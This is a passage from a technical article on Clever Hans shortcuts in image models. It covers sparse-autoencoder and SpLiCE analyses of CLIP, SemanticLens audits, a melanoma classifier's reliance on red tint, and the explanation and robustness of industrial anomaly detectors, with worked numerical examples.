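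*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms by models that look for hazards on construction sites, writes out the top-k version:

z = TopK(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the embedding and ĥ is its reconstruction. The first line computes an activation for every dictionary entry, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining activation by its entry's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to reduce the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², which requires no labels.

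Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is positive for trucks and negative for trees, and the second is positive for logos and negative for dogs. A dictionary could have four entries: truck (1, 0), tree (−1, 0), logo (0, 1) and dog (0, −1). A photograph with the embedding (3, 1) has activations of 3, −3, 1 and −1. With k = 2, the autoencoder keeps truck and logo and reconstructs the embedding exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). With k = 1, it keeps only truck. The reconstruction is then (3, 0), with an error of 1, and the logo is missing from the description although the embedding contains it.

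The main study of such dictionaries in CLIP is *From What to How*, by Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025). They trained dictionaries with 30,000 entries and k = 64 on the photographs in ImageNet. The image encoders they studied cut a picture into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch, plus one extra list called the class token. The dictionary describes the class token, which becomes the embedding after a final rescaling and projection. Training took 3 to 16 hours, depending on the size of the CLIP model.

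### SpLiCE and its fixed vocabulary

A learned dictionary has entries without names. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoided this by using words as the dictionary. They took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, after removing near-duplicates, and computed each one's embedding with CLIP's text encoder. SpLiCE then describes an image embedding z by finding the weights w that minimise

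‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no negative weights.

The columns of C are the word embeddings. The second term adds up the weights, so a larger λ leaves fewer words in the description. The method requires no training, but it has to solve this optimization problem for every image. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in different regions of the space, so Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding. They rule out negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

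With 20 to 35 words per image, the descriptions preserved most of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, which stayed at 96% on STL10 and fell from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007, the photographs with the copyright tags. But the reconstructed embeddings were often no closer to the originals than those from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing information is mostly non-semantic. This is a serious gap when looking for Clever Hans effects, because words are bad at describing features like a scanner's noise or a slight tint.

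SpLiCE has found several odd patterns in standard datasets. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common words for the class "woman". The team confirmed by hand that at least 70 of the class's 600 images show women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. For ImageNet's "face powder" class, the fifth most common word was "benefit", a cosmetics brand whose name appears in the photographs.

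It also recovered a correlation that researchers had planted. In the training images of the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds appear mostly against land backgrounds. "Bamboo" had the highest weight of any word for landbirds in these images, at 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test images, where the backgrounds are more balanced, its weight was 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds.

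These results describe the images as CLIP represents them. They do not show that any classifier uses swimwear to recognise women.

### Automatic labels

Learned dictionaries can include features nobody thought to put in a vocabulary, but then someone has to work out what each entry means. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated this step for individual neurons, and the same procedure works for dictionary entries.

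The program first collects the images that activate an entry most strongly. It embeds them with a second model, a small version of CLIP called Mobile-CLIP, and averages the results. It then compares this average, x̄, with the text embedding t of every candidate label:

s(t) = cos(x̄, t) − cos(x̄, t_empty).

The second term is the similarity to an empty text, which the program subtracts because almost any photograph has some similarity to almost any text. Suppose the average has a similarity of 0.21 to the empty text, 0.30 to "palm tree" and 0.19 to "ox". Then "palm tree" scores 0.09 and "ox" scores −0.02, so the entry gets the label "palm tree". If the list of labels did not include palm trees, no label would score above zero, and the program would flag the entry for a person to inspect.

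Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues used the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, as the expected labels. In the CLIP model ViT-L/14, 17,455 of the 30,000 dictionary entries were active on at least 20 images. The dictionary matched 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in a dataset.

Many entries fitted none of the expected labels well. The study calls them "a large fraction" without giving a percentage in its text, and it judges fit against how well ImageNet's test photographs match their own class names. The labels produce only a shortlist of entries to check, because a poor fit does not make an entry spurious. Entries for clip art, video-game graphics and maps of US states were flagged only because ImageNet has no such classes, but the search also found entries for watermarks, printed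 captions, car logos and electronics brands, all of which are plausible shortcuts.

### Which entries drive a prediction

An entry can be active without affecting the answer. To measure its effect, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues estimate how much the similarity y between an image and a caption would fall if the entry's activation a_j were zero:

R_j = y − y(a_j = 0) ≈ a_j × ∂y/∂a_j.

Suppose a photograph has a truck activation of 4 and a logo activation of 3, and the caption "garbage truck" has an embedding of 0.6 for truck and 0.8 for logo, because CLIP's training captions often repeated the text of a logo. The photograph's embedding has length 5, so the cosine similarity is (4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.96. Without the logo it would be 0.6, and without the truck it would be 0.8. Removing the logo therefore lowers the similarity by 0.36, more than twice the 0.16 drop from removing the truck,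 even though the truck is more active.

The approximation on the right saves a lot of computation because one backward pass through the model gives the scores of all entries, but it can be far from the exact value. In this example it gives the logo 0.13 and the truck −0.13, although removing either one lowers the similarity. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so the approximate scores always sum to zero. They show which entries pull the embedding toward the caption relative to the others, so they are better for ranking entries than for measuring their effects.

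The team checked the rankings by switching off the highest-ranked entries one at a time and measuring how far the similarity to the correct class fell. Their scores generally performed well, and clearly better than random rankings. A simpler score, the activation multiplied by the similarity between the entry's direction and the caption, did about as well when the team removed entries but often worse when they added them back. Ranking by activation strength alone did poorly. In two of the larger CLIP models, some of the most active entries contributed nothing to the output or even worked against it.

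### Failures of text-image probing

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues used these scores to search for mistakes in CLIP's zero-shot classification. For each ImageNet class, they first measured each entry's usual relevance on photographs that belong to the class. They then took photographs of other things that scored high for the class name and flagged every entry whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above usual. People reviewed the flagged entries and found 232 failures of four kinds.

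| Kind of failure | Cases | Effect of fuller prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.055 |
| Words printed in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.005 |

About two-thirds of the failures come from language. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine, and a photograph of the wrong one scores high. The team also tried using each class's full name in phrases such as "an image of a …". The last column shows how this changed the chance that a photograph of the right class outranks one of the misleading photographs. Fuller prompts helped with ambiguous words and printed text but made no measurable difference to spurious correlations, which come from the images.

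The team also trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings. These were less robust to spurious correlations than text prompts, but much better with ambiguous words and printed text. The comparison is not entirely fair to either side. The researchers found the 232 cases by looking for errors that text prompts made, which favours the linear classifiers. They also added 50 spurious features that earlier work had found in ImageNet, and a classifier trained on ImageNet is likely to learn those.

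### Red skin in a melanoma classifier

The study's most detailed case concerns WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin lesions. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to separate melanoma from other lesions, using 3,629 melanoma images and 4,000 others. They also trained a dictionary on several collections of skin images. Two of the dictionary entries that most influenced the classifier responded to a red or pink tint, contributing 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance on average.

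To test this, the team doubled the red channel of the test images. The effect was large:

| Test images | Original | More red |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% correct | 59.9% correct |
| Other lesions | 68.1% correct | 82.8% correct |

The classifier treated redness as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. The change means many more missed melanomas, but the average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to about 71.4%, so a single overall figure would have hidden most of it.

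The edit shows that colour changes the classifier's prediction, but not where in the image the colour has to be. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues treat the tint as a background artifact, but doubling the red channel also reddens the lesion, and they note that redness in a lesion can be a sign of melanoma. An encoder for skin images should probably represent redness, and the shortcut arose in the linear classifier, which gave redness the wrong weight. The team later reduced the problem by training on embeddings with random amounts of red added.

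### Auditing a model with SemanticLens

SemanticLens gives every neuron in a network the kind of averaged embedding described above, so a user can search for "watermark" and get the neurons whose top images are closest to that word. When Dreyer, Berend and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels for "person", they found neurons that responded to hijabs and to dark skin. The figures below are from the January 2025 preprint; Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where the team works, dates the journal version to August 2025.

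The team audited how the network recognises an ox. They listed valid features, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and suspicious ones, such as palm trees. For each neuron, they computed the highest similarity to any item on each list and combined it with the neuron's relevance to the "ox" output. Neurons that matched neither list needed a closer look. Several important neurons matched Indian people, palm trees or carts, apparently because many training photographs show farmers using oxen.

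They then generated images that contained these features but no ox. When an image showed only one of the features, real ox photographs got a higher "ox" score in more than 98% of comparisons. For images that combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, the figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely classes for more than half of these images. The features therefore influence the network's "ox" score, but usually don't raise it as high as a real ox does.

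The audit covered 26 more classes, and each had at least one relevant neuron that did not match a valid feature. Snow contributed to "shovel" and children to "screwdriver". But these findings are based on relevance scores, and a feature can be relevant without changing any of the model's answers.

### What a dictionary can miss

Most dictionary entries are hard to interpret. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues measured how similar each entry's top images are to one another, and most entries scored low. More active entries tended to score higher (correlation 0.75), which helps because they also tend to matter more. But an auditor who ignores low-scoring entries may still miss a shortcut spread across many of them.

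Low reconstruction error does not guarantee good entries either. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known true features and found that better reconstruction did not always mean entries closer to those features. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting noise without learning the true features. The data imitated the internals of language models, so the result may not carry over exactly to image encoders.

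A dictionary also depends on the images used to train and label it. *From Weights to Concepts* criticises methods based on activations for this reason and reads features directly from the encoder's weights. A dictionary trained on ImageNet would probably have no entry for a hospital's corner marker, even if the encoder represents the marker well.

The SemanticLens team ran into a related limit when they audited a melanoma classifier built on the older VGG-16 design. They labelled 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer as responding to artifacts such as red skin, plasters and rulers. Switching off all 40 made the classifier only slightly less sensitive to artifacts that the team inserted into images, so other neurons must have carried much of the same information.

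Both teams' methods label dictionary entries with a version of CLIP, which can have shortcuts of its own. The VGG-16 audit used WhyLesion-CLIP, the encoder in the classifier that treated redness as a sign of harmlessness. The audit did find neurons for red skin, but earlier work had already reported red skin as an artifact and the team had put it on their list. If WhyLesion-CLIP placed reddish photographs close to descriptions of harmless lesions, a neuron that responded to red skin could receive a plausible medical label and go unnoticed. Nobody has shown that this happened, and using a labelling model with different training data would reduce the risk.

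The final step, judging whether a feature is irrelevant, can also be partly automated. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that a model relies on for a class even though the feature rarely occurs with that class in an unbiased setting. Its method found such features for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in an image classifier without human annotation. The accuracy of these judgements is limited by how well the method represents the unbiased setting.

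### Tests with planted features

Researchers can check whether a method finds shortcuts by planting one themselves. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) does this with 5,000 handwritten digits, adding a watermark to every training image of a six. One test set keeps this pattern, and another has watermarks on 20% of images of all digits. A network that relies on the watermark should do worse on the second set, so researchers can confirm the shortcut before trying to explain it.

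*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also uses more realistic images. In one test, a model must recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, and gender goes with hair colour in 98% of the training images. Another test uses 1,000 artificial concepts that share the same dimensions, as features in an embedding do. The task depends on one concept, and a second is planted as a distractor. Because the researchers know the exact direction of each, they can check whether a dictionary method ranks the distractor correctly, which is impossible with CLIP.

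A model will not necessarily use a correlation planted in its data. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for attributes that correlate with a label in the training data, then tests which of them affect the classifier's answers.

Skipping the second step can make a test useless. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a standard test for language models, in which researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies where all the doctors are men, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the dictionary entries most associated with gender. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tried a version of this with Waterbirds but dropped it because the three image models did not seem to have learned the link between birds and backgrounds. Yet a linear classifier that Bhalla and colleagues built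 for Waterbirds recognised 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land, so it had learned the link.

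## Anomaly detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

An anomaly detector gives each image a single score, so an auditor can explain the scores one image at a time, without choosing pairs of images or training a dictionary. Some public industrial inspection datasets also mark the exact pixels of each defect, so the explanations can be checked against them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) compared heatmaps with these markings and found that detectors often gave a defective product a high score because of defect-free parts of the image.

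### Three detectors in one scheme

The 2020 study examined three kinds of detector. Kernel density estimation (KDE) gives a high score to an image that has few training images near it. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, rebuilds the image from that list, and scores the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. After training on normal images, it should rebuild normal images well and defects badly. A deep one-class model uses a neural network to place normal images near a fixed point and scores each image by its squared distance from that point.

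All three fit one scheme of features, distances and pooling:

| Detector | Features | Distance | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | Pixels | To each training image | Soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | Pixels | To the rebuilt image | None |
| Deep one-class | Output of a neural network | To a fixed point | None |

The soft minimum combines the distances to all training images into one score:

o(x) = −(1/γ) log Σ_j exp(−γ ‖x − u_j‖²).

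Here x is the new image, u_j is the j-th training image and γ sets how sharp the minimum is. Only the nearest training image counts when γ is large, while all of them count about equally when it is small.

LRP works backwards through these layers. At the pooling layer, it divides the score among the training images, and the nearest ones get the most:

R_j = [exp(−γ ‖x − u_j‖²) / Σ_k exp(−γ ‖x − u_k‖²)] × o(x).

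At the distance layer, it divides each training image's share among the pixels, in proportion to the squared difference at each pixel:

R_i = Σ_j [(x_i − u_ji)² / ‖x − u_j‖²] × R_j.

Suppose a new image is at squared distances of 10 and 12 from two training images, and γ is set so that each extra unit of squared distance halves the weight. The nearer training image then has four times the weight of the other and receives 80% of the score. If the new image differs from the nearer one by 3 at one pixel and by 1 at another, the squared differences are 9 and 1. The first pixel gets 90% of that 80%, or 72% of the whole score, plus any contribution from the other training image.

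Explaining an autoencoder's anomaly score requires only the distance rule, with the reconstruction in place of a training image. LRP treats the reconstruction as fixed, although it also depends on the input, so the heatmap shows where the reconstruction is wrong but not why. For a deep one-class model, the distance rule divides the score among the network's features, and ordinary LRP then propagates these contributions back to the pixels.

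### The Clever Hans score

Kauffmann and colleagues trained a detector of each kind for every category in two collections. MVTec-AD contains photographs of 15 kinds of product and material. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur or an added zigzag, and the program that made each corruption reveals which pixels it changed. The team then defined

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy.

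Detection accuracy is the chance that the detector gives a random anomalous image a higher score than a random normal one. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect, with negative relevance set to zero. Both run from 0 to 100, so the Clever Hans score runs from −100 to 100. A score near 100 means the detector is almost always right but its heatmap barely overlaps the defect.

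These are some of the highest scores on MVTec-AD. The explanation accuracy follows from the other two figures.

| Detector | Category | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 11.6 | 75.3 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| KDE | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
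| KDE | Grid | 71.7 | 10.3 | 61.4 |

The highest score on the digits was 59.7, for a deep one-class model that detected added stripes perfectly but relied mainly on their edges.

The Clever Hans score can be high for a poor detector. A detector that guesses has a detection accuracy of 50, so with a useless heatmap it scores nearly 50, even though its correct answers are due to chance. The score of 61.4 for grids is therefore weaker evidence of a Clever Hans effect than the 62.6 for wood, where KDE detected the defects.

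Cosine similarity is also lower when a heatmap misses part of the defect. Suppose an image consists of 100 squares and the defect covers four. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image has a similarity of 4 / (√4 × √100) = 0.2, about the same as the toothbrush figure. A heatmap spread evenly over the defect and 12 normal squares has a similarity of 0.5. A heatmap that highlights only one defective square also has a similarity of 0.5, even though that detector doesn't rely on irrelevant parts of the image.

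### Why kernel density estimation measures distance from the mean

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute Clever Hans effects in anomaly detectors more to the detectors' structure than to the training data, and they later said the same of unsupervised models in general. Detectors tested on the same digits fail on different kinds of change. KDE and the autoencoder detected changes in brightness with an accuracy of 100, while the deep one-class model scored 13.7. On digits of a different size, KDE scored 5.0 and the deep one-class model 79.8.

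The clearest structural cause is that of KDE. In spaces with many dimensions, the distances between random points become nearly equal, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. Let d̄ be the average squared distance from the new image to the N training images. The score is then exactly

o(x) = d̄ − (1/γ) log Σ_j exp(−γ (‖x − u_j‖² − d̄)).

If every distance is close to the average, each exponent is close to zero, and exp(t) is approximately 1 + t. The sum becomes N minus γ times the sum of the deviations from the average, which is zero. This leaves

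o(x) ≈ d̄ − (log N) / γ = ‖x − ū‖² + constant,

where ū is the mean training image. The last step uses the fact that the average squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their mean plus the spread of the points around it.

Kernel density estimation (KDE) mostly measures how much an image differs from the average training image. The average of many wooden planks is a fairly uniform brown surface, so each plank's grain makes it differ from that average. On a plank with small holes, KDE's heatmap highlighted the grain much more than the holes. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives a similar example, in which KDE highlighted the grain instead of a liquid stain.

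This also helps explain why KDE nearly always scored blurred digits as more normal than sharp ones. Its accuracy was 8.0 for one kind of blur and 8.1 for another. A blurred digit is probably closer to the mean digit, which is also blurry.

The derivation holds only if γ times the deviations is small. With a large γ, the score depends on the nearest training image instead of the mean, but the grain would still affect it because no two planks have the same grain.

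### The other detectors and a combined one

An autoencoder can rebuild some defects well and some normal details badly. In one photograph of a bottle from above, it rebuilt a large contamination in the centre more easily than some normal patterns near the edge, so the high anomaly score came from the edge. When digits were reduced to their outlines, their insides turned from white to black, but the heatmap highlighted only the contours.

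The deep one-class model for MVTec-AD used features from the image classifier VGG-16. A classifier learns to discard variation that does not matter for its task, which may include defects. On an open zipper, the heatmap highlighted the border between the fabric and the white background much more than the opening. The model also had an advantage over a detector developed using only normal images, because it was tuned on a validation set that included some anomalies.

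Training data can cause the same problem. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports a detector trained with ImageNet pictures as normal examples and the PASCAL VOC horses as anomalies. The detector gave high relevance to the copyright tags in the lower left corner, as the Fisher vector classifier had. But because it was trained on labeled anomalies, this case is closer to ordinary classification than to learning from normal examples alone.

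Because the detectors had different weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues combined them. They rescaled each detector's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, then averaged the scores. The average tends to be high if any of the three scores is very high. On MVTec-AD, the combined detector was less accurate than the deep one-class model but had a lower Clever Hans score, and the team ranked it first on the two measures together. Its heatmaps covered more kinds of features and overlapped more often with the marked defects, though they were still far from matching them.

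The ranking is not very convincing, because the Clever Hans score falls automatically when detection gets worse. The deep one-class model's detection accuracy averaged 87.9 over the 15 categories, compared with 63.6 for KDE and 63.1 for the autoencoder, so adding those two could lower the score without improving the explanations much. The team expected the combination to generalise better but did not test it under changed conditions.

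### Why irrelevant relevance matters

A heatmap divides the whole anomaly score across the image, including the part that a normal image would also receive. Suppose the grain of any plank contributes about 100 to its score, a hole adds 10, and the factory rejects planks that score above 105. The detector catches a plank with a hole because it scores about 110, but about 91% of the relevance falls on the grain. The grain did not help detect the hole, since planks without holes have grain too.

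The threshold is risky because it depends on the grain. If a new camera makes the grain fainter, so that it contributes only 80 to the score, the plank with the hole scores 90 and passes inspection. Kauffmann and colleagues tested for this kind of failure in their 2024 preprint with a detector they named D2Neighbors.

D2Neighbors compares the pixels of a new image with those of the training images and takes a soft minimum of the squared distances, much as KDE does. The team set γ so that, on average, about a quarter of the training images effectively counted. They kept the five MVTec-AD categories in which its F1 score was at least about 0.9: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The F1 score combines missed defects and false alarms:

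F1 = 2 × defects found / (2 × defects found + false alarms + defects missed).

Most of the relevance fell on the defects, but a noticeable part fell on the background. The pixel heatmap could not show what the detector was responding to there.

### Splitting relevance by frequency

An image is a sum of patterns that range from smooth gradients (low frequencies) to fine stripes and checks (high frequencies). The discrete cosine transform computes how much of each pattern an image contains, and its inverse rebuilds the image from those amounts. Kauffmann and colleagues inserted the transform and its inverse in front of the detector as a "virtual layer". The detector still receives the same image, so the anomaly score doesn't change, but LRP can now divide the score among frequencies as well as pixels.

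Let Δ = x − u_j be the difference between the new image and a training image, and let v_k be the pattern with frequency k. The patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so

‖Δ‖² = Σ_k Σ_i Δ_i v_ki (v_k · Δ).

Each term in the sum is the contribution of pixel i at frequency k. With only two pixels, there is one smooth pattern, (1, 1)/√2, and one fine pattern, (1, −1)/√2. If the new image differs from the training image by 3 at the first pixel and by 1 at the second, the contributions are:

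| | Smooth pattern | Fine pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The totals on the right are the squared differences that an ordinary heatmap would show. The totals at the bottom show how much each frequency contributes to the score, and the individual entries show where in the image each frequency matters.

For D2Neighbors, the real defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies, while much of the relevance in the background came from high ones. The high-frequency features included the border of the bottle, printed text on the capsule, specks on the pill, the grain of the wood and individual bristles of the toothbrush, none of which is normally a defect.

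### Changing how images are resized

If the detector depends on high frequencies, removing them should make it perform worse. MVTec-AD photographs are larger than the 224 by 224 pixels that the detectors used, so the team had to shrink them first. They initially used nearest-neighbour resizing, which is fast but produces jagged edges and noise because it discards most of the pixels. To shrink an image to a quarter of its width and height, for example, it keeps only one pixel from each block of 16.

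To imitate a change after deployment, Kauffmann and colleagues switched the test images to a better method with antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels. The new images looked cleaner and showed the same products, but every detector did worse:

| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
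| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The figures are F1 scores from the preprint, averaged over the five categories. The standard D2Neighbors missed 4% of defects before the change and 26% after it. The change smoothed away fine noise that had been adding to every image's score, so many defective products fell below the threshold. The blur columns show a repair the team tried afterwards.

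The two variants support this explanation. Squaring the differences makes large ones dominate, which reduces the influence of faint noise spread across the image. With absolute differences, the noise has more influence, and performance fell most. On capsules, which lie on a rough surface, that version's F1 score dropped from 0.91 to 0.45. With fourth powers, the noise has less influence, and performance fell least.

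PatchCore is a much more sophisticated detector. It computes features for each patch of the image with a pretrained network, WideResNet50, and compares them with a memory bank of patch features from normal images. The score of the image is the distance of its worst patch:

o(x) = max_p min_j ‖φ_p(x) − u_j‖,

where φ_p(x) describes patch p and u_j is an entry in the memory bank. Background noise should matter less here, because only one patch determines the score. PatchCore's average still fell by 0.07, and toothbrushes account for about three-quarters of that drop, with an F1 score that went from 0.89 to 0.64. The team suggests that after smoothing, the thin bent bristles no longer produced a strong enough signal in the network's features, an effect similar to feature suppression in encoders.

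The test was limited to five of the 15 categories, chosen because D2Neighbors did well on them under the old conditions. The F1 score may also make D2Neighbors look better than it was, because MVTec-AD's test sets contain many more defective images than normal ones. If 80 of 100 images are defective, a rule that labels every image defective has an F1 score of 0.89. D2Neighbors scored 0.91 on capsules, whereas the closely related KDE had a detection accuracy of only 56.2 there in the 2020 study, barely above chance.

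The increase in missed defects is easier to interpret, but it depends on the threshold. A factory that noticed the change could reset the threshold using a few normal images taken under the new conditions. The published figures do not show how much of the increase this would reverse.

### Repairing the detectors with a blur

The repair was to place a Gaussian blur with an 11-by-11-pixel window in front of each detector before training, so that training, test and deployment images all pass through it. The blur weakens high frequencies and leaves low and middle ones largely intact.

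After the resizing method changed, D2Neighbors scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96 with the blur. PatchCore did better than it had originally, and its toothbrush score rose from 0.64 to 0.98. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest this may be because blurred images pass through the pretrained network more cleanly than noisy ones.

The blur removes the fine detail that distinguished the two resizing methods, so stable results were to be expected. The more useful finding is that accuracy on the original images did not fall overall, although even among these five categories, PatchCore's score on wood under the old resizing fell from 0.98 to 0.95. An 11-pixel window covers about 5% of the image's width and could erase a hairline crack or a fine scratch. The ten excluded categories might include such defects. Fine detail can be noise for one product and evidence of a defect for another, but the blur removes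 it from every image. The blur also would not help with a change in lighting or background, which affects larger parts of the image.

### Detectors built on foundation-model features

Many recent detectors use features from large encoders trained without labels, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3. These detectors can still be sensitive to irrelevant changes, though better features might reduce the problem. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) tested a simple detector that compares each patch's DINOv2 features with those of the nearest normal patch. Its detection accuracy on bottles was 100, but adding random noise to only the normal test images reduced it to 74.2. A threshold that falsely flagged 5% of the clean normal bottles flagged all of the noisy ones.

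Adding noise raised the scores and led to false alarms, whereas removing it in the resizing test had lowered them and led to missed defects. The effect varied greatly by product. The same noise lowered the average accuracy on cables, hazelnuts, metal nuts and wood only from 98.9 to 98.8.

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) applied noise, blur, colour changes and perspective shifts to several industrial image collections. Accuracy fell from 91.6 to 74.4 for PatchCore and to between 48.6 and 65.2 for five other detectors. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec-AD with random textures, which lowered the results of popular detectors by 1.7 to 16 percentage points and sometimes changed which detector performed best.

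A newer collection, MVTec AD 2, contains photographs of each scene under at least four lighting conditions. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mixed lighting cut one detector's score for locating defects by 51.1%. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) found smaller effects on image-level accuracy. Overexposure slightly improved the accuracy of two versions of the same detector, while another lighting change lowered it by 1.72 points for one and 5.07 for the other. These results come from a single training run, with only 4 to 12 normal images in each comparison.

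The largest gap between benchmarks appears on AeBAD-S, a collection of aircraft-engine blades photographed with changes in background, lighting and viewpoint. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, list these detection accuracies:

| Detector | MVTec-AD | AeBAD-S |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 68.5 |
| RAD, which uses DINOv3 features | 99.6 | 74.8 |
| Dinomaly | 99.7 | 80.3 |
| NFAD | 99.0 | 91.0 |

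The changed conditions probably explain only a small part of this gap, because the blades are also much harder to inspect than MVTec-AD's products. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, PatchCore scored 71.9 on the blades without the changes and 70.3 with them. Cao and colleagues' detector did about as well on blades photographed under the training conditions (90.6) as on average (91.0).

Their more interesting result is about why harmless changes are hard to filter out. They altered normal images in ways that should not matter, such as by changing the brightness or background, and recorded how each patch's features moved. They then used these movements to estimate the 32 main directions of harmless change in the 768-dimensional DINOv3 features. If defects moved the features in different directions, a detector could ignore these 32.

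On AeBAD-S, however, these directions accounted for 42.0% of the squared deviation for defective patches and 42.1% for normal patches, compared with about 4% expected by chance. The direction of a patch's deviation is therefore not enough to distinguish a defect from a change of lamp.

Ignoring these directions still helped, because it reduced the effect of the changed conditions while shrinking the deviations of normal and defective patches by similar proportions. This raised NFAD's accuracy on AeBAD-S from 86.7 to 91.0. The weakest result, 86.0, was for changes in viewpoint, which the artificial alterations had not covered.

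Muhamath tried a filter that needs no artificial alterations. It removes the part of the deviation that follows a common pattern across many patches and keeps what is concentrated in a few, on the assumption that defects are local. This raised accuracy on the AeBAD-S blades from 67.8 to 72.9 but lowered it from 98.9 to 91.3 on the four clean MVTec-AD categories. Even on the blades, the filter improved results for only three of the four kinds of damage. Accuracy on the fourth, breakdown, fell from 88.9 to 78.0, apparently because the filter removed some of the evidence of damage.

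## How classifiers inherit shortcuts from a pretrained encoder

Whether a classifier inherits a shortcut from its encoder depends largely on how strongly the encoder represents the spurious feature and whether that feature correlates with the correct label in the developers' own data.

### A score made of similarities

The COVID-19 classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues built on PubMedCLIP was a linear support vector machine (SVM). Like any linear probe, it computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, plus a constant:

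f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + θ.

A positive score means COVID-19. Training an SVM means finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and the resulting weights are always a weighted sum of the training embeddings, w = Σ_i α_i Φ(x_i). The number α_i is positive for training scans with COVID-19, negative for the others, and zero for scans far from the boundary. Putting this into the first formula gives

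f(x) = Σ_i α_i ⟨Φ(x_i), Φ(x)⟩ + θ.

The score is therefore a weighted sum of the new scan's similarities to the training scans, the same similarities that BiLRP explains. If the new scan is similar to a training scan because both have writing on them, the writing contributes to the score. The same holds for other linear probes that start from zero weights and learn by gradient descent, because each training step adds multiples of training embeddings to the weights.

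The writing's contributions can cancel if it is equally common on positive and negative training scans.

### A probe on the toy encoder

The toy encoder that outputs (object, 2 × logo) shows what happens when a spurious feature appears in only one class. The object value is 1 for a garbage truck and −1 for a pickup, and the logo value is 1 if the photograph has a logo and −1 if it doesn't. In the training photographs, every garbage truck has a logo and no pickup does, so the embeddings are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The probe should output 1 for garbage trucks and −1 for pickups.

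Many pairs of weights do this perfectly, including (1, 0), which ignores the logo, and (0, 0.5), which ignores the truck. Training usually favours small weights, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.2, 0.4), which is also the SVM's solution. Its sum of squares is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the logo alone and 1 for the truck alone.

| Photograph | Embedding | From the truck | From the logo | Score |
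|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck, logo | (1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Pickup, no logo | (−1, −2) | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Garbage truck, no logo | (1, −2) | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Pickup, logo | (−1, 2) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

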